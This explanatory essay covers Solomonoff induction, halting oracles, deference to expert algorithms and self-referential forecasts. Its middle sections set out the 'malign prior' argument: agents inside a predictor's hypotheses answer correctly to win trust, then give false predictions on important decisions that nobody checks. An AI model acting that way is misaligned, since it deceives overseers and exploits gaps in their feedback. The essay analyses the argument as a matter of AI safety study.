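The log-loss bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to forecasts and always betting on 1 is a policy. A program that turned the policy into forecasts by always giving 0 a probability below 2^−100 would lose more than 100 bits every time a 0 appeared. Knowledge of the sequence helps the person choose bets even though it doesn't improve the probabilities for individual bits.

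### The aliens' device

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai argued that the problem would return even if the class of hypotheses were enlarged to include halting oracles. Suppose the hypotheses are everything that some richer logic can describe. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal system can't define truth for its own sentences, so the richer logic can't describe a device that decides whether any given sentence of that logic is true. If aliens claimed to have such a device, a reasoner with these hypotheses would give their claim probability zero, whereas Dai thinks we would give it a small positive probability.

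One commenter suspected that the device was impossible, since it would have to answer questions about itself. Dai replied that the device decides sentences of the logic, not sentences about the universe that contains it. The commenter then tried to describe the device indirectly, through a set theory written in the same logic. Dai answered with a sentence for which the device described this way would output "true" and the aliens' device would output "false". Dai wanted an induction method that assigns positive probability to a truth-telling device for every formal language, or else a principled reason for assigning such devices zero probability.

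Another reply under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* was that Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities to what we observe the aliens' device do, not to whether the device is genuine. Every finite record of those observations has a positive probability, so the reasoner never observes anything it had ruled out. This is correct for finite records, but the complete infinite series of answers, which nobody will ever see, has probability zero.

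In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) still treats the aliens as an open problem. He asks why anyone should be certain that a program produces all our observations, and he thinks the difficulty affects every formal prior he can come up with.

### An argument from Berry's paradox

Dai's second argument is a version of Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer that no phrase of fewer than twenty words can define" has fewer than twenty words, so it seems to define a number that no such phrase can define.

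Dai put a probabilistic version to Yudkowsky and others in 2009, having already stated variants elsewhere. For any probability distribution P over the positive integers, there is a smallest integer x to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. This describes x in one short sentence. If things with short descriptions should get a reasonable share of probability, x should get far more than P gives it, so P can't be a universal prior.

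As a smaller example of the same construction, suppose P gives each positive integer n a probability of 2^−n. The first integer with a probability below one in a million is 20, and a short program can find it by checking 1, 2, 3 and so on. This works for any P that a computer can calculate, which shows that no computable P is universal. The construction fails for Solomonoff's distribution because no program can calculate the probabilities needed for the search. Commenters therefore objected that the sentence about x isn't a description in the relevant sense.

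Dai answered that it should count as one. Dai wrote that we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

The argument doesn't depend on description length. When the researcher Abram Demski asked about this in 2009, Dai constructed a second distribution, P′, that P fails to dominate. For each n, P′ assigns probability 1/3^n to the smallest x for which P(x) is below 1/3^^^n, and it assigns every other integer a fixed multiple of its probability under P. At these values of x, the ratio P′(x)/P(x) exceeds 3^^^n/3^n, which grows without limit, so no fixed positive weight w satisfies P(x) ≥ w × P′(x) for every x.

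The construction works against any definable prior, including any replacement for Solomonoff's. A commenter in 2010 concluded that it therefore can't help us choose between priors. The construction also gives a human no forecasting advantage over Solomonoff's mixture, because P′ is uncomputable when P is Solomonoff's distribution. A person with a computable brain can define and discuss P′ but can't forecast with it.

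### Using an oracle without having one

Even if the mixture can't represent a halting oracle, it may be able to use one. In a strategy described by a commenter under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, we ask the aliens with the supposed oracle which programs halt. We then assign no chance of halting at any step to the programs they say run forever, and a small chance at each step to the others. We mix these forecasts with those of a fallback method in case the aliens are wrong. This strategy is computable, so the mixture includes it.

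The reasoner could come to trust such a strategy, because a program can treat a signal as random when predicting the signal and still rely on it when predicting other things. So the reasoner need not dismiss the aliens' past correct answers as coincidence or assume that further answers will be uninformative.

For example, suppose two boxes print the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program made of random bits eventually stops. In the long run, no program predicts these digits better than a coin toss. The second box prints each digit just after the first. Under one hypothesis, the boxes are independent fair coins, so each matching pair has probability 1/4. Under another, the first box is a fair coin and the second copies it, so each matching pair has probability 1/2. If the copying hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, it has 1,024 times the other's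 weight after 20 matching pairs. If these are the only two hypotheses, the reasoner now expects the next pair to match with probability 0.9995 and gives probability 0.999 to the boxes matching forever. A reasoner that considered the matches a coincidence would still give the next one a probability of 1/2.

The reasoner has learned how the boxes are related without identifying what they print. It assigns probability 0 to the exact infinite sequence of digits, just as it does to the complete series of correct answers from a halting oracle.

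A halting oracle is less useful to a Solomonoff reasoner than to a person. We can never observe that a program runs forever, only whether it has stopped by a particular step, and the reasoner's mixture includes programs that find this out by running the program for that many steps. The oracle's answers save a great deal of computation, which helps a person but not a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

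Demski distinguishes between having a halting oracle as a hypothesis and having the hypothesis that the oracle is always right. This resembles philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. We use the word "Paris" when we say that Paris is large, and mention it when we say that "Paris" has five letters.

Demski treats a hypothesis as a way of generating predictions, and someone can know about a hypothesis without being able to generate its predictions. Someone with a halting oracle can consult it to predict whether a program will stop. Someone without access to the oracle can still believe that it is always right, but this yields only conditional predictions, such as "if I could check its answers, I would never find a mistake". The first person can't share this method without sharing the oracle. Demski thinks that people's hypotheses may be similarly hard to share. If a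 hypothesis consists of a mass of neural connections, the person who holds it may be unable to convey it perfectly to anyone else.

Demski also asks whether a person with an oracle "calls" it, as one piece of code calls another, or "observes" it, as one reads an instrument, and thinks that both descriptions can fit. Only "observes" fits a Solomonoff reasoner, because its hypotheses are ordinary programs, which can't call a halting oracle and can only observe the answers that a box has already printed. This difference can affect bets made before an answer is printed. Before the box prints its answer for program number 1,001, a reasoner that could call the oracle would already know the answer, but a Solomonoff reasoner might not. Once the box has printed it, both can use it.

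The simulated human believes that the oracle box is always right, but can't calculate its answers. The Solomonoff reasoner, by contrast, runs a program that makes the human's forecasts without assigning any probability to the human's claim about the box.

### What each side means by "believe"

The 2010 argument counts a reasoner as believing that the box is a halting oracle if it forecasts as someone with that belief would. Under that definition, the argument's conclusion is largely correct. A Solomonoff reasoner can come to rely on the box, as long as doing so improves its forecasts. Another commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* made this case for AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff's mixture. The commenter wrote that AIXI's predictions about the black box will be as good as any human's because "the human is in there somewhere", and suggested thinking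 of the hypotheses as all the computable ways of predicting the universe rather than all the computable models of it.

For the objectors, though, the reasoner believes the box is a halting oracle only if it gives positive probability to a world in which the box is right about every program. This literal reading treats each program as a description of a possible world, and the program's weight as the probability that we live in that world. Every possible world is then computable, so a reasoner that sees a halting oracle has to conclude that the oracle is really something else. On the instrumental reading, a program is only a way to make predictions, and its weight reflects its length and how well it has predicted so far.

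The Bayesian calculation is the same whether a program is read literally, as a description of the world, or instrumentally, as a tool for prediction. Suppose the leading program rounds every quantity to sixteen digits and uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers from a fixed rule. On the literal reading, the world is deterministic and its quantities come in tiny steps. On the instrumental reading, the rounding and the generator are conveniences, and the world may be continuous and truly random. A scientist who published the program could state which reading they intended. The mixture contains no such statement, and adding one for either reading would not change the program's weight.

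The claim that the reasoner "considers the human mistaken" also depends on reading its leading program literally, as an account of what is inside the box. The reasoner's forecasts for the box may be exactly the same as the human's, and in that case the two disagree only under the literal reading.

Betting odds may show what a reasoner believes, but ordinary bets have to be settled by something we can observe. Matolcsi avoids this requirement by imagining a choice between two prizes. Under one, a happy planet appears somewhere far away if a claim is true. Under the other, the planet appears if a random number generator produces a number below 0.1. Somebody who has no preference between the prizes gives the claim a probability of 10%, even if nobody ever learns whether the planet appeared. Matolcsi doesn't think this works for every question. If the claim is that we live in a simulation, for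 example, it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it.

A person could choose between these prizes when the claim is that the box is a halting oracle. The Solomonoff mixture can't, because it assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, and the planet never appears in them. It would first need a rule for deciding, for each program, whether the planet exists. The literal reading provides one by treating the world as whatever the program computes. Under that rule no world contains a halting oracle, so the reasoner would choose the random number generator at any odds above zero.

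## When is an algorithm's output a reason to believe what it says?

Suppose a reasoner is considering a claim X, and an algorithm is about to print "yes" or "no" in answer to it. The reasoner is 90% sure that the algorithm will print "yes". It gives X a probability of 60% if the answer is "yes" and 20% if the answer is "no". Its probability for X is therefore

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

Predicting the algorithm's output determines only the 0.9, the reasoner's probability that the algorithm will answer "yes". If the reasoner simulated the algorithm in full, it would know the answer, and a "yes" would raise its probability for X to 0.6. But simulation wouldn't change the 0.6 itself, which depends on how the algorithm's answers relate to the truth.

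The three numbers also imply how reliable the reasoner thinks the algorithm is. By Bayes' theorem, it expects a "yes" with probability 0.54 / 0.56 = 0.96 if X is true and 0.36 / 0.44 = 0.82 if X is false. Since the algorithm usually prints "yes" either way, a "yes" is weak evidence for X. A "no" would be much stronger evidence against X, because it is about five times as likely if X is false as if X is true.

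### Treating an algorithm as an expert

Many algorithms print a probability instead of "yes" or "no". A reasoner defers to such an algorithm about X if, for every number p,

P(X | the algorithm's probability for X is p) = p

The weather program that printed "rain, 80%" didn't meet this condition, because the reasoner gave rain a probability of only 0.32 after seeing the forecast.

If the condition holds, the reasoner's probability for X must equal the average of the algorithm's possible outputs, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each one is. Suppose it is 90% sure that the algorithm will print 0.8 and 10% sure that it will print 0.3. Its probability for X is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If it were certain that the algorithm would print 0.8, it would already give X a probability of 0.8 before anyone ran the algorithm. So a reasoner that defers to an algorithm and can predict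 its output ends up adopting that output as its own probability.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this condition in 1984 for a person's own future opinions and called it the reflection principle. In the wording of Spohn (2023), if tomorrow's probabilities are "such and such", today's probabilities conditional on that fact should be the same. In his 1988 theory of higher-order probabilities, Haim Gaifman applied the condition to other sources of probabilities and called a source that satisfies it an expert. A source is an expert only relative to a particular person, since two people can reasonably react to the same forecast in different ways.

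Spohn adds that the reflection principle holds only under restrictions. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would cloud his judgement. Likewise, a reasoner that expects a program to malfunction on long inputs shouldn't adopt the probabilities it prints for them, even if the program is an expert on short ones.

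### Experts that doubt themselves

The condition can also fail when nothing malfunctions. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if it isn't certain that its own probabilities are the expert's. For example, the best-informed person in a room may not be sure they are the best informed, and a program may assign a probability below 1 to the output it will print.

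A simple example has two possibilities, a and b. The expert gives a probability of 0.7 to a if a is true, and 0.4 if b is true. Anyone who learns that the expert's probability for a is 0.7 can therefore be certain of a, but the deference condition requires a probability of 0.7. Nobody can satisfy the condition while leaving open the possibility that the expert is modest.

A popular repair is to adopt the probability the expert would have after learning its own opinions. In the example this gives a probability of 1, as it should. But Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired condition allows deference to an expert that is always wrong. Suppose the expert gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever of a and b is true. On learning its own opinions, this expert too would become certain of the truth, so the repaired condition holds. Yet someone who considered a and b equally likely, and let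 the expert choose between $1 bets on a and b, would lose $1 every time.

Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let it choose using your goals and its probabilities than choose using your own current probabilities. They prove that this is equivalent to Total Trust, which requires that, for any quantity and any threshold t, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate is also at least t. Both are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An expert that assigns probability 0.9 to a when a is true, and 0.8 to b when b is true, passes this test even though it is modest.

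The thresholds must apply to every quantity, not only to the probabilities of claims. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a person trusts an expert about every claim but shouldn't let the expert decide whether to take a gamble. The gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three possibilities is true. The expert would take the gamble whatever opinions it turned out to have. But the person assigns the three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, which give the gamble an expected loss of 0.26.

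Most expertise covers only some questions. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same paper, describes a forecaster, Alice, whose predictions about rain are worth following.

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | Your probability of rain after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 2/5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

Before you hear Alice's forecast, your probability of rain is 0.4. If you learn that hers is exactly 0.75, yours becomes 0.7, so you don't meet the original condition. But if you learn only that hers is at least 0.75, yours becomes 0.75, as Total Trust requires.

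To see the difference, suppose a bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. If you give rain a probability of 0.4, you would refuse the bet. Alice would accept whenever she gives rain a probability of 0.75 or 1, and leaving the choice to her earns you $1.20 on average. You would do better still to hear her forecast and accept only when she is certain of rain, which earns $1.87 on average. The reasoner in our opening example could likewise use a simulated reasoner's output as evidence without adopting it as its own probability.

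### Knowing everything another algorithm knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, asks when a question-answering system knows everything that another computation knows. He allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position. If a program prints 1 for some number and would have printed 0 if the number weren't prime, we can say that it knows the number is prime.

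It would be too much to ask that the better-informed system be more accurate about everything, because even true information makes some estimates worse. If a die has landed on 4, learning that the result is even raises the probability of a 2 from 1/6 to 1/3. Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs, E1 and E2, from the vantage point of a third, E. He writes E[X] for E's estimate of a quantity X. Then E1 dominates E2, as seen from E, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ,

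E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

Φ can be almost any simple piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. If Φ is "E1's estimate of X is about 0.7 and E2's is about 0.2", then E must expect X to be about 0.7. If Φ mentions only E1's estimate, the equation is roughly the deference condition. Christiano also allows Φ to include information about E2, which requires E1 to already include everything useful in E2. This relation is called epistemic dominance, and it is different from the dominance of a mixture over its hypotheses.

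Epistemic dominance depends on the vantage point, because E's trust in E1 depends on what E knows. From Paul's vantage point, a debate that he judges might satisfy the condition, but a debate that Alice judges can't unless he believes that she knows everything he does.

Wei Dai objected that X might be something only E knows, such as a random number it has just thought of, in which case no E1 could satisfy the equation. Dai suggested a weaker condition: once E has learned E1's estimate of X, further information about E1 and E2 should not change E's estimate of X. Christiano replied with a counterexample, restated here with two sealed envelopes, one containing 1 and the other 0. E knows which envelope someone will open but not what is in it, while E1 and E2 know the contents but not which envelope will be opened. Let X be the number in the opened envelope. E learns nothing from E1's estimate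 of X, which is 1/2. But if E then learns which envelope E2 thinks contains the 1, E knows X exactly. Dai's condition fails here, even though E2 knows nothing that E1 doesn't.

A reasoner's trust also depends on how a computation arrives at its answers. Suppose one program finds the 10,000th prime by counting through the primes, while another just prints a stored number, and both give the correct answer, 104,729. A reasoner that has read both programs but hasn't computed the prime itself has much better grounds to trust the one that counts, since the stored number might be a guess. The reasoner needs such grounds because of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't yet computed. Epistemic dominance is therefore a property of the descriptions of computations, not just their outputs.

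The definition can fail when X concerns the expert itself. If X is defined as 1 minus E1's estimate of X, an estimate of 1/2 is exactly right. But if X is 1 when E1's estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, no estimate is correct, so E can't adopt E1's estimate once it knows what that estimate is. The problem is caused by the sudden jump in X at 1/2. Christiano suggests that a consistent definition would need at least some form of continuity, which rules out such jumps, and he isn't sure that his definition is the right one.

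### From good forecasts to facts about the world

Christiano is most concerned with programs that people trust only because they have worked. In his main example, a search tries many simple programs, picks one, f, that correctly predicts the answers to past questions, and applies it to new questions. Someone who only copies f's forecasts may miss other information in its calculations.

Some kinds of f are easy to learn from. If f deduces its outputs from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", its good record makes the axioms more probable, and a Bayesian can follow the deductions. If f is instead an atom-by-atom simulation of a room with Alice and Bob in it, it contains a lot of information about them, but nothing in a list of atoms marks which ones are Alice. To extract the information, a reasoner needs a bridging hypothesis, a claim about how quantities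 inside a program correspond to things in the world.

In the strangest of Christiano's cases, f forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each row and its matching column are meant to represent a claim, and the entry where two claims meet is meant to be the probability that both are true. The program contains only constraints that such probabilities must satisfy. For example, if claims i and j together imply claim k, the entry for i and j can't exceed the entry for i and k. Another constraint, positive semidefiniteness, follows from the fact that the average of a squared number is never negative. Of the tables that satisfy the constraints, f chooses the one with the highest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries, and prints its entry for "the market will rise".

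We can work through a very small version. It has a row for something already known, a row for "the market will rise", and a row for "a large fund has secretly decided to buy shares". Assume that such a purchase always makes the market rise. If a is the probability that the market rises and b is the probability that the fund buys, the constraints give this table:

| | Known fact | Market rises | Fund buys |
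|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 1 | a | b |
| Market rises | a | a | b |
| Fund buys | b | b | b |

The determinant is b × (a − b) × (1 − a). Its three factors add up to 1, so their product is highest when each is 1/3. The solution is b = 1/3 and a = 2/3, and f prints 2/3. Without the fund's row, the determinant would be a × (1 − a), and f would print 1/2.

If f's forecasts keep succeeding, a Bayesian can easily learn that f predicts the market well. But the program never prints the 1/3 for the fund, and people may never find out what the fund decided. To use the 1/3, the reasoner must first work out that the third row is about the fund, and then decide whether to trust the number.

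Christiano compares two explanations of f's success:

- (a) If we impose the constraints that follow from the intended correspondence and then maximise the determinant, we get a table that makes good predictions.
- (b) Under the intended correspondence, tables with higher determinants describe the actual state of the world.

Explanation (a) supports the market forecasts, but gives no particular reason to trust the 1/3. Explanation (b) applies to the whole table.

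Explanation (b) may still be simpler, because it explains both why the constraints in f match facts we already know, such as the effect of a large purchase on the market, and why f's forecasts succeed. If the table describes the world, we should expect both. Otherwise, the reasoner needs one claim to connect the constraints to the world and another to explain the good forecasts.

If leaving out the extra claim makes (b) ten bits shorter than (a), a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives (b) 1,024 times the weight of (a). Both explanations fit the market record equally well, so a longer record wouldn't change this ratio. The reasoner would trust the 1/3 because its prior favors simple explanations.

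Christiano hopes that (b) is simpler exactly when we would believe the table after careful thought. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to the example. Solomonoff's mixture can't provide one by itself, because (a) and (b) differ about a decision by the fund that may never affect any observation. The reasoner would need hypotheses about both the fund and the market record.

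There is a mathematical argument for why the highest determinant tends to give accurate beliefs. But Christiano doesn't want to rely on it, because a reasoner might find f without finding the argument, and other successful methods may have no such argument.

### A record covers only what someone has checked

People don't always need a track record to trust an algorithm. Christiano gives the example of an automated mathematician that prints only theorems whose proofs have passed a proof checker. We would trust it mainly because we understand why it works. If a program is opaque, its track record may be the only evidence we have.

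In a later discussion, Christiano considered a source of mathematical intuitions like those of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who often stated results without proofs. After proving many of the source's claims, we might trust it and want to use its intuitions about claims we can't prove. A Bayesian can reason that the source's statements are generally true. Dai objected that the same evidence fits the hypothesis that they are true only in the cases we can check, and that this hypothesis might keep a probability of almost 50%. Christiano asked where the 50% came from.

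The number depends on the prior. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions, and the reasoner considers three hypotheses about it. The source may be reliable (prior probability 0.08), which means it is always right. It may be selective (0.02), which means it is right on every question that someone will check and wrong on all others. Or it may be a guesser (0.9), with a 0.5 chance of being right on each question.

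| Correct answers so far | Probability that the next checked answer is right | Probability that an unchecked answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.797 |
| 20 | 0.999996 | 0.800 |

The checks soon rule out the guesser, but the reliable source stays four times as probable as the selective one, however many answers the reasoner checks. Trust in unchecked answers therefore levels off at 0.8. It would level off at 0.5, as Dai feared, if the reliable and selective sources had equal priors.

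In a mixture over programs, the selective source seems to be at a disadvantage because it needs extra code to recognise which questions someone will check. Christiano also thought a source that was merely unreliable on unchecked questions would probably not cause a catastrophe. He worried more about a source that gives true answers to win trust and exploit it later.

### Agents inside short programs

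Christiano argued earlier that Solomonoff's mixture gives a lot of weight to sources like this. Mark Xu develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" here means that agents inside the hypotheses could influence the mixture's predictions to serve their own goals.

Since the mixture places no limit on running time, a short program in it can simulate a universe for billions of years. One such universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify both a universe in which intelligent life evolves and a rule for reading a series of bits from one place in it.

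The inhabitants of such a universe might work out that their universe is a short program, and that the bits at some easily specified place in it count as predictions in the mixture. If they wanted to influence a Solomonoff reasoner in another universe, they could predict the reasoner's data correctly and put their predictions in that place, so that their program gains weight. When the reasoner faced a decision they cared about, they could switch to a false prediction.

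The shortest program for a task can be roundabout. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in this version is to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, then put ordinary Python in quotation marks. In the same way, the shortest program that predicts our observations might do so indirectly, by running a simpler universe whose inhabitants predict them.

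The selective source would then no longer be at a disadvantage. Xu considers the objection that a program that predicts correctly and later turns malign must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. The answer is that the program contains the laws and starting conditions of a universe, not an instruction to turn malign. The universe's inhabitants work out the strategy themselves.

The writer nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture, so the inhabitants can't compute its forecasts or simulate anyone who uses it. At least on a strict reading, they can't search for universes where someone relies on it. They could still study reasoners that use computable approximations, but then the argument has to be about those approximations.

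Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument for another reason. Wyeth thought that if Solomonoff's mixture assigns a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, then we should take that possibility seriously too, and there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) rejects this view because the mixture doesn't account for the fact that whatever makes predictions about a universe must be part of it. A program that simulates our universe directly must also specify where the data come from, and the possible sources include the inside of a star as well as a robot's camera. The simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions, so their program needs no extra code for much of this information.

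Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work, and guesses that the mixture probably isn't malign "in practice". For the attack to succeed, the simulators' universe must be simple, and intelligent life must appear there fairly quickly, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The simulators must also care a great deal about other universes and have enormous computing power.

### An honest predictor with different evidence

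Matolcsi thinks Solomonoff induction makes the argument needlessly complicated. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines a powerful machine that always tries to give honest predictions. An alien civilisation demands territory from humans, who ask the machine whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in.

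The machine considers that someone may be simulating it. Simulating the machine and its observations would take little compute, so there may be many simulations for every real decision. If the simulators prefer the aliens' values, they can make the simulated president approve whenever the machine recommends giving in.

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.9 to being in such a simulation. In the simulation, the president approves of giving in and disapproves of war. In the real world, the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2. The machine then assigns approval a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after a war, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 after giving in. If the humans are certain that they aren't in the simulation, they assign approval a probability of 0.9 after a war and 0.2 after giving in.

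The machine has different evidence from the humans, though it has neither miscalculated nor lied. Matolcsi imagines a farmer who asks why simulators would bother to simulate a farmer if they only wanted to influence the machine. The farmer's own existence is evidence against a simulation that contains only the machine, but the machine can't be sure that the farmer exists. From the humans' point of view, the machine lacks evidence they have, so they shouldn't adopt its probabilities.

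Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. A decision about territory matters much more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute, say 100 times as much. Even if the humans accept the machine's 0.9, the weighted value of war is 0.1 × 100 × 0.9 = 9, and the weighted value of giving in is 0.1 × 100 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. War would then have the higher value under the machine's own probabilities, even though the machine predicts that the president will almost certainly disapprove.

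### Does more data remove the danger?

John Wentworth, who reviewed Xu's essay, pointed out that the malign prior argument seems to conflict with the guarantee that Solomonoff's mixture predicts almost as well as any program it contains. If our data come from a computable world, some program predicts them correctly. Programs whose agents give false predictions lose weight relative to that program, so with enough data those agents should lose their influence.

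The log-loss bound limits how often the agents can mislead the reasoner. Suppose their program has a million times the weight of an honest program, a lead of about 20 bits. If their program gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,000 when the honest program is nearly certain of it, the lead shrinks by about 10 bits. After two such mistakes the programs have roughly equal weight, and after a third the honest one has about 1,000 times the weight of the other. Wentworth noted that we can't know how much data is enough, because no program can compute the constant in the guarantee.

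Christiano answered that the agents could still do harm if the reasoner gets no feedback on some important decisions and the agents can recognise which ones. The agents could then make false predictions about those decisions and correct ones everywhere else. They would lose no weight, because the reasoner would never observe the outcomes that show the false predictions to be wrong. Christiano agreed that the malign prior wouldn't matter if the reasoner got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from its mistakes.

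Wentworth welcomed this framing and said that, for every kind of decision the agents can recognise, we would have to know the right choice so that we could train the predictor on suitable examples before relying on it. Christiano replied that we would also have to find the dangerous cases in advance, since a single false prediction could do irreparable harm.

Wentworth also suggested that the problem would disappear once we had better ways to handle worlds that depend on the predictor's own forecasts. The usual guarantee covers only computable worlds, and these aren't computable because Solomonoff's mixture isn't. Christiano didn't see why this would help. He thought a predictor that used a reflective oracle would seem to face the same problem.

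A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that limits the length and running time of programs. Its total prediction error has a similar bound. Another commenter replied that a program with goals could wait any length of time before making a false prediction. It could also mislead the reasoner about the results of actions the reasoner was unlikely to take, since nobody could check those predictions.

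Christiano himself doubted that malign priors would matter much in realistic cases. The attack works only if the reasoner runs, or at least reasons about, hypotheses containing agents much more intelligent than itself. He argued that a reasoner with enough computing power to do that is using the power badly, and that its designers would want to fix this even if the agents were harmless.

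## What happens when a hypothesis runs the reasoner's own procedure?

Laplace's rule, a simulated mathematician and the inhabitants of a small universe all reason differently from the Bayesian that evaluates them. A hypothesis that runs the Bayesian's own procedure instead predicts by running the same calculation that the Bayesian is still carrying out. The Bayesian needs the hypothesis's forecast to finish its own, but the hypothesis can't produce one until the Bayesian's calculation has finished.

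### The regress

Suppose a reasoner has two hypotheses about tomorrow's weather. The first sets the chance of rain at 0.8, and the second sets it at whatever the reasoner itself predicts. To make a forecast, the reasoner runs both hypotheses. Running the second starts a new copy of the reasoner, which also runs both hypotheses and so starts another copy. This continues without end, so no copy ever finishes its calculation.

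A model that contains the reasoner must also contain the reasoner's model, but the resulting size isn't the problem. A program can include a full description of itself, as a quine does when it prints its own code. A model can also store rules instead of values, just as "each term is twice the one before" describes an infinite series in seven words. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* uses both methods to put a complete description of a computer into that computer's own memory.

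In the essay's example, the difficulty arises when a program tries to work out from its description the first answer it will ever print, so that it can print the opposite. The search may never finish. If it doesn't, the program never prints an answer, so there is no first answer to find, even with unlimited computing power.

The regress also depends on which forecast the hypothesis uses. If the hypothesis sets the chance of rain tomorrow to whatever the reasoner predicted for today, the calculation goes back one day at a time and stops at the first day. The calculation is circular only if the hypothesis needs the same forecast that the reasoner is trying to calculate.

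A real computer would run out of time or memory before completing many rounds. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers how an imaginary forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic, would handle this limit. If the machine has an accurate estimate of its computing power, it may crash while simulating something as demanding as itself. If its estimate is too low, it simulates a weaker version of itself, which may simulate a weaker one still, and the crash may happen deep inside the simulation. The level above the crash then predicts what would happen after it, the next level up predicts what would happen given that prediction, and so on to the top. According to the essay, each level comes closer to a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct when the machine takes it into account.

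### Three equations

We can look for a fixed point directly, without running any copies. Let m be the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1, w the current weight of the own-procedure hypothesis, and r the combined forecast of all the other hypotheses. If the own-procedure hypothesis turns m into a forecast f(m), then

m = w × f(m) + (1 − w) × r

A consistent forecast is a value of m that satisfies this equation. Whether one exists depends on what the hypothesis does with m.

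If the hypothesis copies the mixture's prediction exactly, then f(m) = m and the equation becomes m = wm + (1 − w)r. Subtracting wm from both sides gives (1 − w)m = (1 − w)r. As long as w is less than 1, the only solution is m = r, so the mixture makes the same forecast as it would without the hypothesis.

The data can't change the hypothesis's weight either. By Bayes' theorem, its new weight after a 1 is w × m / m, which is w, and the same cancellation happens after a 0, so no evidence can confirm or refute the hypothesis.

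For example, we can add a copying hypothesis with weight 0.1 to the drawer of coins, leaving 0.54 for the fair coin and 0.36 for the bent one. After one toss of heads, the copy still has weight 0.1 and the other two have 0.45 each, so the next forecast is 0.625, as it was without the copy. If the coin is bent, the bent-coin hypothesis can never have a weight above 0.9, but the reasoner's forecasts still approach 75% heads.

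If the reasoner gave the copy all its weight, the equation would be m = m, and any forecast at all would satisfy it.

**Reversing.** Suppose instead that the hypothesis swaps the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1, so that f(m) = 1 − m. Then

m = (w + (1 − w)r) / (1 + w)

With w = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the reasoner's probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.82 / 1.1, or about 0.745. The reversing hypothesis gives 1 a probability of about 0.255. Unlike the copy's forecast, this one differs from the reasoner's, so the next bit changes the hypothesis's weight, which falls to about 0.034 if the bit is 1 and rises to about 0.293 if it is 0.

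**Predicting the opposite of the forecast.** Suppose the hypothesis predicts 1 with certainty when m is less than 1/2, and 0 with certainty otherwise. Let w = 0.1 and r = 0.5. If m is less than 1/2, the hypothesis predicts 1, so m = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If m is at least 1/2, the hypothesis predicts 0, so m = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Both cases contradict their assumption, so no forecast is consistent.

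In the table, the computer cuts off the regress after a few levels. The innermost copy stops and outputs 0.5, and each level above it uses the forecast from the level below.

| Hypothesis | r | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.797 | 0.7997 | 0.79997 | 0.8 |
| Reversing | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.743 | 0.7457 | 0.7454 | 0.7455 |
| Betting against | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | none |

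When the hypothesis copies or reverses the reasoner's forecast, the error shrinks tenfold with each level because the hypothesis has only a tenth of the weight. Two or three levels would be enough for most purposes. But when the hypothesis bets against the reasoner, extra levels don't help, and the forecast depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. The Predict-O-Matic's steps towards a fixed point therefore aren't guaranteed to reach one.

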